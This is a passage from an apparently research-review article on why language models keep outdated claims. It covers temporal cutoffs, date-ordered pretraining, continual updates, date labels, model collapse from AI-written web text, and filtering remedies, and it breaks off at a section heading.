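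A model's answers don't always fit the last year of its training data best. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) asked models 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables without specifying a date. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the correct ones for every year. LLaMA 2's answers fitted 2019 best, although its training data ran to September 2022.

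F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest LLaMA 2 model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 against whichever year's answer matched best. The second score is higher partly because a wrong answer is more likely to resemble a correct one when it is compared with several years' answers, but the gap also suggests that many of the model's answers had once been right.

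The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 other questions and their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. Its score for 2022 rose to 27.9. Because the training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, the model probably drew on newer answers it had learned in pretraining but did not give by default. Fine-tuning on answers from random years generally did not have this effect.

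This result is compatible with the limits of fine-tuning that Longpre and colleagues found, because LLaMA 2's pretraining data already included text from 2022, whereas a model pretrained on text up to 2013 has no newer answers for fine-tuning to bring out. Even for LLaMA 2, fine-tuning worked better with 2019 as the target year than with 2022. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the corpus contained too little text about the most recent facts. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the last year before a cutoff usually has the least coverage.

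*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* compares two ways of dating a base model. The first, used by Cheng and colleagues, finds the monthly version of Wikipedia articles that the model predicts best. The second uses verb tense. If the model continues "In 2019 there" with "was" or "were", 2019 counts as past, and the estimate is the first year for which present or future forms are more likely than past ones.

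| Model | Newest training data | Best-matching Wikipedia version | First year not treated as past |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Across 13 models, estimates of the date of the newest data were off by an average of 2.71 years with the Wikipedia method and 0.85 years with the tense method. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* therefore recommends verb tense for estimating when a developer stopped collecting data. But the Wikipedia method's larger error is more informative about outdated claims. OLMo 2 7B treats 2023 as the recent past, yet it predicts the 2018 versions of Wikipedia's most edited articles better than later ones. The match depends on wording as well as facts, so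 the model may have learned some later changes to those articles. Still, a model can estimate the current year almost correctly while its information about the world is much older.

### Training on snapshots from oldest to newest

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) compared the usual shuffled training with date-ordered training. They trained two models with 6 billion weights, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. One model received the text in random order. The other received it in date order, snapshot by snapshot, with about 315 billion tokens per year, and the researchers saved a copy after each year's data. Before testing a copy, they trained it for another 30,000 steps at a falling learning rate, as developers usually do at the end of pretraining.

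For the KairosQA test, they took 7,167 subject–relation pairs from Wikidata, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach. The answer for each pair had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. They kept only the most popular fifth of subjects, so that a wrong answer was less likely to mean that the corpus had never covered the subject. About 60% of the pairs concerned sports teams' players or the winners of awards. Each question named a year, and the model had to rank four answers. The wrong answers came mainly from neighbouring years, so a model had to link the answer to the right year to do better than chance (about 25%).

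The shuffled model's accuracy was highest for 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance for 2024, although its training data included snapshots from 2024. The pattern was nearly the same in copies saved much earlier in the run. Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 also did worse on more recent years. Within a family, larger models scored higher overall, but their accuracy declined in the same way.

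By contrast, each yearly copy of the date-ordered model did best on the year just before its last snapshot. The first row of the table gives the final copy's accuracy for five of the years.

| Model | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final date-ordered model | 34.1% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Equal average of the eight yearly models | 29.7% | 26.9% | 25.2% | 24.6% | 23.7% |
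| Average weighted heavily towards later models | 32.3% | 31.7% | 33.8% | 33.5% | 29.6% |

In its best year, the final model ranked the right answer first only 38.6% of the time. When choosing between two answers for 2024, it was right about 58% of the time. Training in date order clearly made the model more likely to choose the newer answer, but it still often chose an older one. The model also did much better on popular subjects when it wrote its own answers. Its F1 score for 2024 was about 40 out of 100 for the most popular tenth of subjects and 10 to 15 for the less popular half.

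The date-ordered model gained recent knowledge partly in exchange for older knowledge. Fabre and colleagues tried to recover the older knowledge by averaging the weights of the yearly models, but this made the results worse in every year. They also tried replay, in which educational pages from 2020 made up half of the text in the last 30,000 steps. Accuracy on older years improved slightly when the model ranked given answers, but it fell for 2021 to 2025. Changing the proportion of old pages only traded accuracy on older years against accuracy on recent ones. On standard benchmarks of general ability, the date-ordered model lagged behind for more than half of the training but had caught up by the end.

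The comparison between the two models has a serious weakness, because they were trained on different years. The shuffled model's snapshots ran from 2020 to 2024 and the date-ordered model's from 2018 to 2025. Only the final date-ordered model was trained on pages from 2025, many of which presumably discuss 2024. The researchers point out that the 2018 and 2019 pages were of lower quality and so gave no advantage, but that doesn't rule out an advantage from the 2025 pages.

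The yearly copies provide better evidence. The copy that stopped at 2024 and the shuffled model were both trained on data ending in 2024, but the copy did best on facts from 2023, while the shuffled model did best on facts from 2020 or earlier. The extra year of data therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though a shuffled run on exactly the same snapshots would settle the matter. Fabre and colleagues suggest that the shuffled model does better on older facts because they recur across many Common Crawl snapshots, but they did not test this explanation.

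### The same facts in a different order

Zhao and Zhu (2026) avoided this problem in *Specialists Learn Faster* by training models on the same facts and changing only the order. They invented 25,000 people with six attributes each, some of which, such as employer, changed several times between 2000 and 2024. Each person appeared in 1,000 short records. One group of models, with 110 to 682 million weights, was trained on each person's records from oldest to newest, and another group was trained on the records shuffled.

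The date-ordered models did well on the records they had just been trained on and poorly on records from other years. They went through the data five times, and each time they relearned the early years and then forgot them. The models trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any year in the period when the records included the year.

The difference arises because date order makes the year almost useless for prediction. In shuffled text, records that give different employers for one person can come close together, and only the year explains the difference. In date-ordered text, neighbouring records for a person usually agree. Zhao and Zhu measure the value of the year as

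*R* = (lowest possible loss without the year) − (lowest possible loss with the year).

*R* equals the conditional mutual information between the year and the attribute's value. It measures how much knowing the year helps predict, say, a person's employer when the name is already known. Over short stretches of the date-ordered text, *R* was close to zero, so training barely rewarded a model for linking facts to years. Date order therefore made the newest version win mainly by overwriting the older ones, even when every record began with its year.

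Results from these models can't explain why Fabre and colleagues' shuffled model did so badly on 2024, because the invented people had records throughout the period, whereas a web corpus contains many more pages about older facts than about last year's.

Date order also made later corrections easier. Zhao and Zhu taught trained models a changed fact, such as a different employer, until the new answer became more probable than the old one. Without year labels, the smallest model needed 51 training steps if it had been trained in date order and 88 if it had been trained on shuffled data. Across all model sizes and versions of the data, date-ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to change a fact or learn one about a new person.

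The number of steps *N* approximately followed

*N* = *D* / (η *A* ‖*g*‖),

where *D* is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, ‖*g*‖ is the size of the first gradient and *A* is a constant. In the example above, the date-ordered model started with a gap 1.27 times as large, because it held the old answer more firmly relative to the new one. But its gradient was 2.82 times as large, so each step moved it further. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the new answer is true, so a model that is easier to correct is presumably also easier to mislead.

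### Updating one model for eleven years

In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues simulated a developer who keeps updating one model, using 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated them on each of the other 113, dividing the remaining tokens equally. Their longer runs used 440 billion tokens in total, or about 2.9 billion per update.

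The simplest learning rate schedule for such a scheme raised the rate to the same peak at the start of every month and then lowered it. The model learned the newest month well but forgot earlier ones. Another schedule also lowered the peak from month to month, so later updates changed the model less. With this schedule, the model forgot less but learned slightly less from each new snapshot.

The other main choice was how much older text to replay. In one version, half of each month's tokens came from the new snapshot and the rest came equally from all earlier ones. In another, every snapshot so far had an equal share, so by the end the new one supplied less than 1% of the tokens.

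For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, on all the snapshots available at the time. The table shows the average difference in log-perplexity from the last of these models, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Method | Current month | Earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| Same peak learning rate, no replay | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| Falling peak, no replay | −0.002 | 0.058 |
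| Same peak, half new text | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Same peak, equal share for every snapshot | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| Falling peak, half new text | 0.016 | −0.002 |
| Seven models trained from scratch | 0.037 | −0.003 |

Some models were updated with a peak learning rate that fell from one update to the next and with training data that was half new text. When tested on earlier months, they almost matched models retrained from scratch, and they did better on the current month, with 2.6 times less computation. Retraining looks worse on the current month partly because it was so infrequent that the latest retrained model was up to about two years out of date. With the same number of training tokens up to a given month, a model trained from scratch still did somewhat better than an updated one.

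Whether replay helped depended on the subject. Li and colleagues tested the models on answers from question-and-answer sites and on the manuals for the programming libraries NumPy and PyTorch. These are the results for material from about the same time as the latest snapshot, and lower numbers are again better.

| Material | No replay | Half new text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 |
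| NumPy manual | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| PyTorch manual | −0.002 | 0.032 |

NumPy dates from 1995, and useful pages about it were most common in the earlier snapshots. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so much of the replayed text was older than the library. A mathematical proof from 2014 is usually still valid, but programming advice from that year may no longer work. A developer who uses one replay ratio for the whole web therefore keeps too little of the text that stays valid or too much of the text that goes out of date.

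The models sometimes retained old facts even when they forgot old snapshots. Li and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted names in Wikipedia passages from different months. Even without replay, a model often did best on a month's passages years after training on that month's snapshot. The models evidently kept learning those names from later snapshots. New snapshots could likewise bring back an outdated claim that the developer had deliberately stopped replaying.

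The results from *TiC-LM* measure how well a model predicts text, not how often an outdated answer becomes less probable than its replacement. KairosQA tests the latter more directly.

### More weight, later training or a date label

Recency weighting can work through the amount of newer text or through its position in training. The effect of the amount follows from the earlier result that a model's probabilities tend towards the shares in its training text. If a share *s*₁ of older text and a share *s*₂ of newer text gives the stale version, and newer text makes up a proportion *w* of what the model reads, the overall stale share is

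*x* = (1 − *w*) *s*₁ + *w* *s*₂.

Suppose 60% of older pages on a claim give the outdated version, but only 10% of newer pages do. The current version then becomes the majority once newer pages make up more than a fifth of the text. If newer pages make up half, 35% of the text is outdated. A developer can increase the share of newer pages by repeating them or by dropping some older ones.

Training on newer text last has a similar effect without changing the proportions. In an example from ordinary development, OLMo 2's base training ended with a smaller, selected body of text that was newer overall than the text before it. According to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, the first year that the model did not treat as past moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one during this final stage, and the change remained after post-training.

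Later fine-tuning had much less influence on verb tense. When the researchers fine-tuned eight models on text with altered years, only one adopted the intended year. This suggests that the end of base training is a better time to add newer text than post-training. However, the test measured which year a model treats as the present, and that could change without the model's facts changing.

With either method, newer text gains influence at the expense of older text. Date labels are meant to avoid this trade-off by teaching the model which version belongs to which period. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) further trained T5, a model that fills in missing words, on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with a label such as "year: 2014" before each text. For comparison, they trained one model on the same articles without labels and nine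 separate models on one year each.

They tested the models on statements about different years with a name missing, such as the team Cristiano Ronaldo played for in a given year. For 2010 to 2018, the F1 score was 28.1 without labels, 28.5 with separate yearly models and 29.6 with labels. The gain is small, but the labels corrected some answers. When asked who headed the British government in 2011, the unlabelled model named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the labelled model correctly named David Cameron.

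The labels helped more when the researchers added articles from 2019. The unlabelled model learned the new material but got worse on the years 2010 to 2018. The labelled model kept almost all of its earlier knowledge as long as new articles made up no more than 60% of the mixture. With equal amounts of old and new text, it needed only 10,000 further steps to match a labelled model trained for 300,000 steps on all the years together. The old and new versions followed different labels, so they were no longer alternative answers to the same prompt.

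Later researchers built on this idea. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a model that learned to estimate a document's date, fill in hidden dates and detect swapped dates. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, called an expert, on each two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024. To answer a question about a given date, their system excludes every expert whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest. This reduced answers based on later events by up to 15%.

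That design prevents a model from using future knowledge, but it does less to make the newest version win. A question about today doesn't require the system to exclude any experts, so those trained on old text still influence the answer.

Labels also work best when the user's question includes a label, and most questions don't. A developer could add today's date to every prompt, but as the Vietnamese province test showed, recent assistants do not always act on it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, in models trained on artificial languages, labels describing each document improved performance on long prompts but made the models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. If date labels have the same effect, a model could become less able to infer the period of a short, undated question.

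Training in date order may also make a model rely less on date labels. Zhao and Zhu's date-ordered models made little use of the years in their records, while the shuffled models relied on them. Shuffling labelled text may therefore be better for developers who want a model to know both the past and the present, while training in date order may be better for those who mainly want the latest answer.

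### When newer text is not corrected text

All of these methods need a date for each page, and the easiest one to get is the crawl date. That date is often misleading, because new snapshots contain many old versions of pages. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages, if every crawl collects all the old pages again, the corpus is 39% stale after the third crawl. Even a model that followed only the newest snapshot would rely on data that was 30% stale, compared with 10% for the pages written since the previous crawl.

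Publication dates are better, but they don't always match the period a text describes. Dhingra and colleagues note that news articles also discuss past events and future plans. Only about 4% of the sentences in their collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and only about half of those mentioned the year of publication. For the other 96%, the publication date was only a rough guide to when the statement was true.

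A more basic limitation is that giving newer text more weight helps only if newer text is less stale than older text. In the formula above, raising *w* lowers the stale share only when *s*₂ is smaller than *s*₁, and it can never bring the share below *s*₂. Newer text is usually less stale when the fact that changed is who serves as prime minister or head coach. KairosQA and the question sets from *Set the Clock* and Dhingra and colleagues consist almost entirely of such facts, so recency weighting has succeeded on the cases that suit it best.

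Retracted findings are a much harder case because later papers that cite them rarely acknowledge the retraction, as Hsiao and Schneider found. Not all of these papers repeat the claim, but if most that repeat it treat it as sound, the newer literature supports it nearly as strongly as the older literature did. Training on the newer papers repeatedly, or last, would then do almost nothing to weaken the claim and could even strengthen it.

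Newer data also can't make a model favour a correction to a technical document if web pages don't repeat it. Gracia found almost no web pages with the corrected wording of Internet standards.

Some errors become more common with time. "Vegetative electron microscopy" spread mainly through recent papers, so a corpus that favours recent papers gives the phrase more weight. Favouring newer text also favours new rumours over older, accurate accounts, at least until someone corrects the rumours. A model trained in date order on data that ends before the correction would learn the false version last.

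## Do models' own outputs keep old claims alive?

A language model can learn an outdated claim from old web pages and repeat it in an answer that someone publishes online. A crawler can then collect that answer for the next model's training corpus. Because the new page has a recent date and new wording, neither recency weighting nor deduplication will filter out the claim.

### How much web text models have written

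*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, leaving out pages with very little text, and ran them through detectors, programs that try to recognise machine-written text. They estimated the detectors' error rates from labelled examples and from pages crawled before 2022, when models had written almost nothing on the web. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

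| Pages in August 2026 | Share with model-written or model-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| The few hundred most central sites | 11.6% |
| The least central sites, such as small businesses and personal pages | 27.5% |

These figures cover all pages in a snapshot, including those that have been online for years, so the share of model text among new pages is probably higher. Visokay and colleagues cite a count by the company Graphite, which found that the share among newly published English articles stopped rising in early 2025. The overall share can still grow as long as new pages have a higher share of model text than existing ones.

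The figures also provide little information about where a page's facts came from. A shop owner who asks a model to tidy up a product description supplies the facts, while someone who asks for an article on a medical subject may publish whatever the model generates from its training. Only the second kind of page passes a model's outdated associations on to later models, and the survey can't distinguish between the two. The survey also covers raw crawls, which developers filter before training, and this may raise or lower the share.

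### Training only on a model's output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about training models on other models' outputs. It defines model collapse as a process in which models' outputs pollute the training data of the next generation, which then learns a distorted picture of reality. A model loses rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

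Three kinds of error can arise when models train on other models' output. A finite sample can miss rare items by chance, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. The first is enough to cause collapse by itself. Suppose a model learns the exact share of each version of a claim in its training text, then writes a new corpus of the same size by sampling from those shares. Each later model trains only on the corpus written by the one before it. The shares drift randomly with each generation, and a version that drops to zero can never return, so eventually only one version is left.

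Shumailov and colleagues show that a version's probability of being the one that survives equals its share of the original data, because sampling doesn't change that share on average. If the stale version starts at 60%, its average over many runs stays at 60%. Every run ends at either 0% or 100%, so the stale version must reach 100% in 60% of runs, and in those runs the correction disappears altogether. Whether a version is true therefore doesn't affect its chance of surviving collapse.

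For their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token passage and had it generate the next 64 tokens, creating an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given one passage about medieval church towers, the first model generated text about Revival architecture, while the fifth generation produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

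### Keeping the old text

Developers rarely discard their old corpus, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared accumulating data with replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and then trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The loss on real test stories rose from generation to generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Models still got worse when the researchers replaced the data with purely synthetic text equal in amount to the accumulated data, so the extra text that accumulation provides doesn't explain the result.

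They then proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The original data follow *y* = *x* · *w** + noise, where *w** is the true relationship. The first model estimates *w** from *T* data points. It then generates new values of *y* from its estimate, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from. With *d* input variables and noise of variance σ², the first model's expected error is

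*E*₁ = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If each new dataset replaces the last, an earlier theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues gives the error of the *n*th model as

*E*ₙ = *n* *E*₁.

If the datasets accumulate, it is

*E*ₙ = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) *E*₁,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *E*₁. The tenth model's error is therefore ten times the first model's under replacement but only 1.55 times under accumulation. The difference arises because the *i*th dataset makes up only 1/*i* of the accumulated data when a model first trains on it. Its noise shifts the estimate by 1/*i* as much, and squaring the error turns this into 1/*i*².

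This theorem is reassuring about random errors, but it assumes that the original data are right. *w** stands for whatever produced the first corpus. If most of that corpus describes something that has since changed, the theorem implies that later models stay close to the outdated description. The set-up also adds no new human text after the first round, so corrections cannot enter the training data.

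### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 publications for *Position* and found eight definitions of the term. The paper's lead author also worked on the accumulation experiments. Some definitions count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only an error that grows without limit. The rest include a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare content, the appearance of invented content and smaller gains from more data.

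Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which the error of an image model trained on accumulating synthetic data doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions rely on the unrealistic assumption that all earlier data is deleted, but that the threat to rare content is real. None of the eight definitions of collapse covers whether a superseded claim keeps its share of a model's probability.

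Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion about mixtures of real and synthetic data. They also studied linear regression, but assumed that the synthetic data follow a different relationship from the real data. As the dataset grows, the ordinary errors shrink, but an extra error remains, approximately

ζ = *p*² *D*,

where *p* is the synthetic share of the data and *D* measures the mismatch between the two relationships. This is the basis for the often repeated warning that 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. At that share, the extra error is only one ten-thousandth of *D*, and at 24% it is about 6%. "Collapse" here means that adding more data in the same proportions eventually stops helping, not that the model writes nonsense.

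The two regression results are compatible because they concern different errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed fresh random noise, which partly cancels out as data accumulate, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues analysed a consistent mismatch, which doesn't. An outdated claim is much more like a consistent mismatch. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that deviate from the real distribution as synthetic, so their formula would apply equally to old human text. The persistence of such a mismatch also fits the earlier rule that a model's probabilities tend towards the shares in its corpus, because adding more text of the same kind doesn't change those shares.

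Later theory has mostly refined the conditions under which collapse occurs. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved for simple models that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse, so the data must grow faster to prevent it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe collapse as generally irreversible and say that a small share of synthetic data can cause it.

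On the real web, models learn from one another's outputs as well as their predecessors'. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research had examined the long-term effects of this. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models and data sources as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one learns from another. They prove for a range of statistical models that errors stay under control if every model learns, directly or indirectly, from a reliable source, here meaning one that keeps supplying data from the distribution the models are meant to learn. An archive of old web pages does not meet this definition for facts that have changed, even though the archive itself is stable.

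### Losing a rare correction and keeping a wrong majority

Research on model collapse often treats rare content as worth protecting, and for corrections this is right. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the number of generations before models stop producing a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. Suppose a model replaces 1,000 pages with 1,000 of its own, and the chance that each new page repeats a claim equals the share of old pages that contained it. A correction on one page has a 37% chance of vanishing in that step, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.37. For a correction on three pages the chance is 5%, and for a claim on 600 pages it is practically zero.

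Accumulation prevents this loss by keeping the page with the correction in the corpus, but it also keeps the 600 pages with the old claim. Results that bound average error don't show that the old claim will fade. Test loss is averaged over a huge number of tokens, so a model could assign nearly all its probability to the wrong date for one event without visibly changing the test loss.

Developers also use models to rewrite web pages for training, which can improve average performance while old claims survive. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of data. Some mixtures included Common Crawl pages that a 7-billion-weight model had rewritten in the style of a source such as Wikipedia, or as questions and answers. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten and two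 thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on ordinary text alone. Newly invented textbook chapters did worse. Models trained only on these chapters had notably higher loss than models trained on web text, and a mixture with two thirds chapters was worse than one with a third.

Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training and measured loss, not what happened to individual claims. But a faithful rewrite of an outdated page repeats its outdated claims in new wording and perhaps a more formal style, both of which can strengthen what a model learns.

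### The 1,000 pages again, with a model writing half of the new ones

The earlier illustration began with 1,000 pages, 600 of them stale, and each crawl added 500 human pages, 50 of them stale. If each crawl also adds 500 pages written by the latest model, trained on everything collected so far, the outcome depends on how often that model writes the stale version rather than the current one.

If it repeats them in proportion to their shares, the first model writes 300 stale pages, because the stale share is 60%. The first crawl therefore raises the stale total to 600 + 50 + 300 = 950 out of 2,000, or 47.5%. The second model writes 237.5 stale pages on average, which gives 1,237.5 out of 3,000. In general, if *x*ₙ is the share after *n* crawls,

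*x*ₙ₊₁ = [(*n* + 1.5) *x*ₙ + 0.05] / (*n* + 2).

Subtracting 10% from both sides shows that each crawl multiplies the share's distance from 10% by (*n* + 1.5)/(*n* + 2). The share still falls towards 10%, but much more slowly than before.

If the model always gives the majority version, all 500 of its first pages are stale. The number of stale pages becomes 600 + 50 + 500 = 1,150 out of 2,000, or 57.5%. The stale version is still in the majority, so the next model also writes 500 stale pages. Every crawl adds 550 stale pages out of 1,000, and the stale share after *n* crawls is 55% plus 5%/(*n* + 1).

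| Crawls added | Human pages only | Model repeats versions in proportion | Model always gives the majority version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 43.3% | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 41.3% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 37.3% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 26.8% | 55.5% |

If a model repeats each claim in proportion to how often it appears in the training data, the share of pages making the outdated claim takes 31 crawls to fall to 20%, compared with eight when people write all the new pages. If the model always repeats the majority claim, the share never falls below 55%, even though nine in ten new human-written pages are correct.

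This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the permanent majority depends on several assumptions. One is the amount of model text. If a share *h* of new human pages is stale and models write a share *w* of all new pages, the stale majority can last only if

*w* ≥ (½ − *h*) / (1 − *h*).

If 10% of new human pages were stale (*h* = 10%), models would have to write at least 44% of new pages on the subject to keep the old claim in the majority. Visokay and colleagues estimate the models' share at 24% for the web as a whole and 33% for English pages. In the example, the old claim would lose its majority after the first crawl at 24% and after the second at 33%. But if *h* were 30%, a model share of 29% would be enough to keep that majority. People may also pick up the old version from models' answers, which would raise *h*. This feedback could affect values as well as facts.

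Timing also matters, because a model that follows the majority blocks a correction if it starts writing while the correction is still in the minority, and speeds it up if it starts later. If one crawl of purely human pages had come first, the stale share would have been 43.3% when the model started writing, so the model would have repeated the current version every time. After the next crawl, the stale share would be 28%, compared with 35% for human pages alone, and it would continue to fall towards 5%.

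The last assumption is how strictly the model follows the majority. Developers and users can control this with the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random when raised and more predictable when lowered. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to its probabilities. At 0.3, a model with a probability of 60% for the stale version would write it 79% of the time, if the versions differed by only one token. The stale share in the example would then be 52%, 46% and 41% after the first three crawls, so the stale version would still lose its majority. At these proportions, it keeps its majority permanently only if the temperature is below about 0.04.

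However, assistants can be more one-sided than one would expect from their temperature. In Phan and Nguyen's test on Vietnam's new provinces, most of the models that knew about the reform rarely gave the new province alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.3 and 1, and models deteriorated faster at the lower one when generated data replaced the earlier data. They left for future work fully deterministic writing, where the old majority claim is most likely to persist.

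### Experiments that follow particular claims

Very few experiments follow a particular false or outdated claim from one generation of models to the next. Tian and Rizoiu, for example, did not train a second model on the first model's output.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, come closer, because they tested factual knowledge over six stages of training. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a true continuation of a passage than to a false one. A continuation counted as "true" if it agreed with the original paragraph, so a model would score well for remembering an outdated claim in that paragraph. The results are also totals over many facts, so they don't show whether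 any particular claim persisted.

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, followed individual claims through prompts instead of training. Liu chose 12 facts, such as the location of a NASA briefing, and made a false version of each. Four language models then wrote short articles from a packet of sources, most of which gave the false version. In one branch of the experiment, each new packet included two articles from the previous round, while in the other, outside material replaced those articles.

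| Final-round articles (96 in each branch) | Outside material | Returned articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| Endorse the correct version | 25 | 22 |

Returning the articles made the false claim slightly more common, but the models endorsed it less often. In the NASA case, all eight final articles in that branch gave Houston as a possible location, neither endorsing nor rejecting it. The models had begun to report the claim as something other people were saying, which still passed the full claim to the next writer.

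The increase is small, and one of the four models, Kimi-K2.6, accounts for six of the seven additional articles. Two of the other writing models also judged the articles, although they agreed on the direction of the changes. Liu supplied three false accounts for every correct one in both branches, which explains why the false claim was so common in each.

The experiment didn't change any model's weights, so it can't show what a later model would learn from such articles. Slocum and colleagues' results on warnings give some reason for concern, because an article that attributes a claim to "most community posts" gives a weaker signal than the disclaimers they tested. A direct test would train several generations of models on a corpus where the researchers know every copy of a claim and its correction, and measure the probability each generation assigns to the claim and to the correction.

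### Can filtering and checking break the loop?

The usual reply to worries about collapse is that developers select which model-written text they train on, and the evidence that selection helps is fairly good. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which checking synthetic data prevented collapse, detecting machine-written text reduced it, and even weak data helped models improve after careful curation.

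In experiments by Luo and colleagues, models generated new exercises in mathematics and science, and a stronger outside model checked and corrected the answers. The procedure concentrated on exercises near the limit of what the model could do. Qwen-3-4B's average score on four tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human data. Every method in the comparison used the same checker, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking. The researchers also found that ordinary synthetic data could strengthen skills a model already had while weakening others. One model got better at questions about money and worse at questions about algebra.

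A checker works well for arithmetic because the right answer never changes. For an outdated claim, the checker needs information about the correction, and a model trained on the same web pages may have the same stale association. In the 1,000-page example, a checker that also followed the majority would approve all 500 stale pages and reject any that gave the current version. To avoid this, it would have to consult a source outside the loop, such as an up-to-date register of office-holders or a database of retractions.

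Removing model-written pages doesn't require anyone to know which version is right, and removing only some of them can still help. If a detector caught half of the model's pages in the example, each crawl would add 250 of them, and stale pages would no longer be the majority after two crawls. But the detector would also remove model-written pages with the current version, and any human-written pages it flagged by mistake. Accuracy also varies by language. In a multilingual test, one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tried caught only 15% of the non-English machine-written text, so they used it only on pages with English text.

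Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried a method that needs no separate detector. Models tend to assign unusually high probabilities to text they generated, so the researchers excluded from the training penalty any token that the model already gave a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. This let them train models on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance fell.

This could help with old claims, though the researchers didn't test it for that. Once a model assigned an old name a probability above 90%, further pages with that name would no longer reinforce it, but pages with the new name would still reinforce the new one. At 60%, as in the example, the threshold would make no difference.

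## What can developers do about old text they cannot take off the web?

Developers can't make a journal or newspaper delete an old page, but they can remove or replace the text before training, label it, alter the trained model, or have the model look up current documents when it answers. Most of these methods need a record of what has been corrected because they target particular claims, unlike recency weighting, which favours newer text in general.

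### Matching lists of corrections to a corpus

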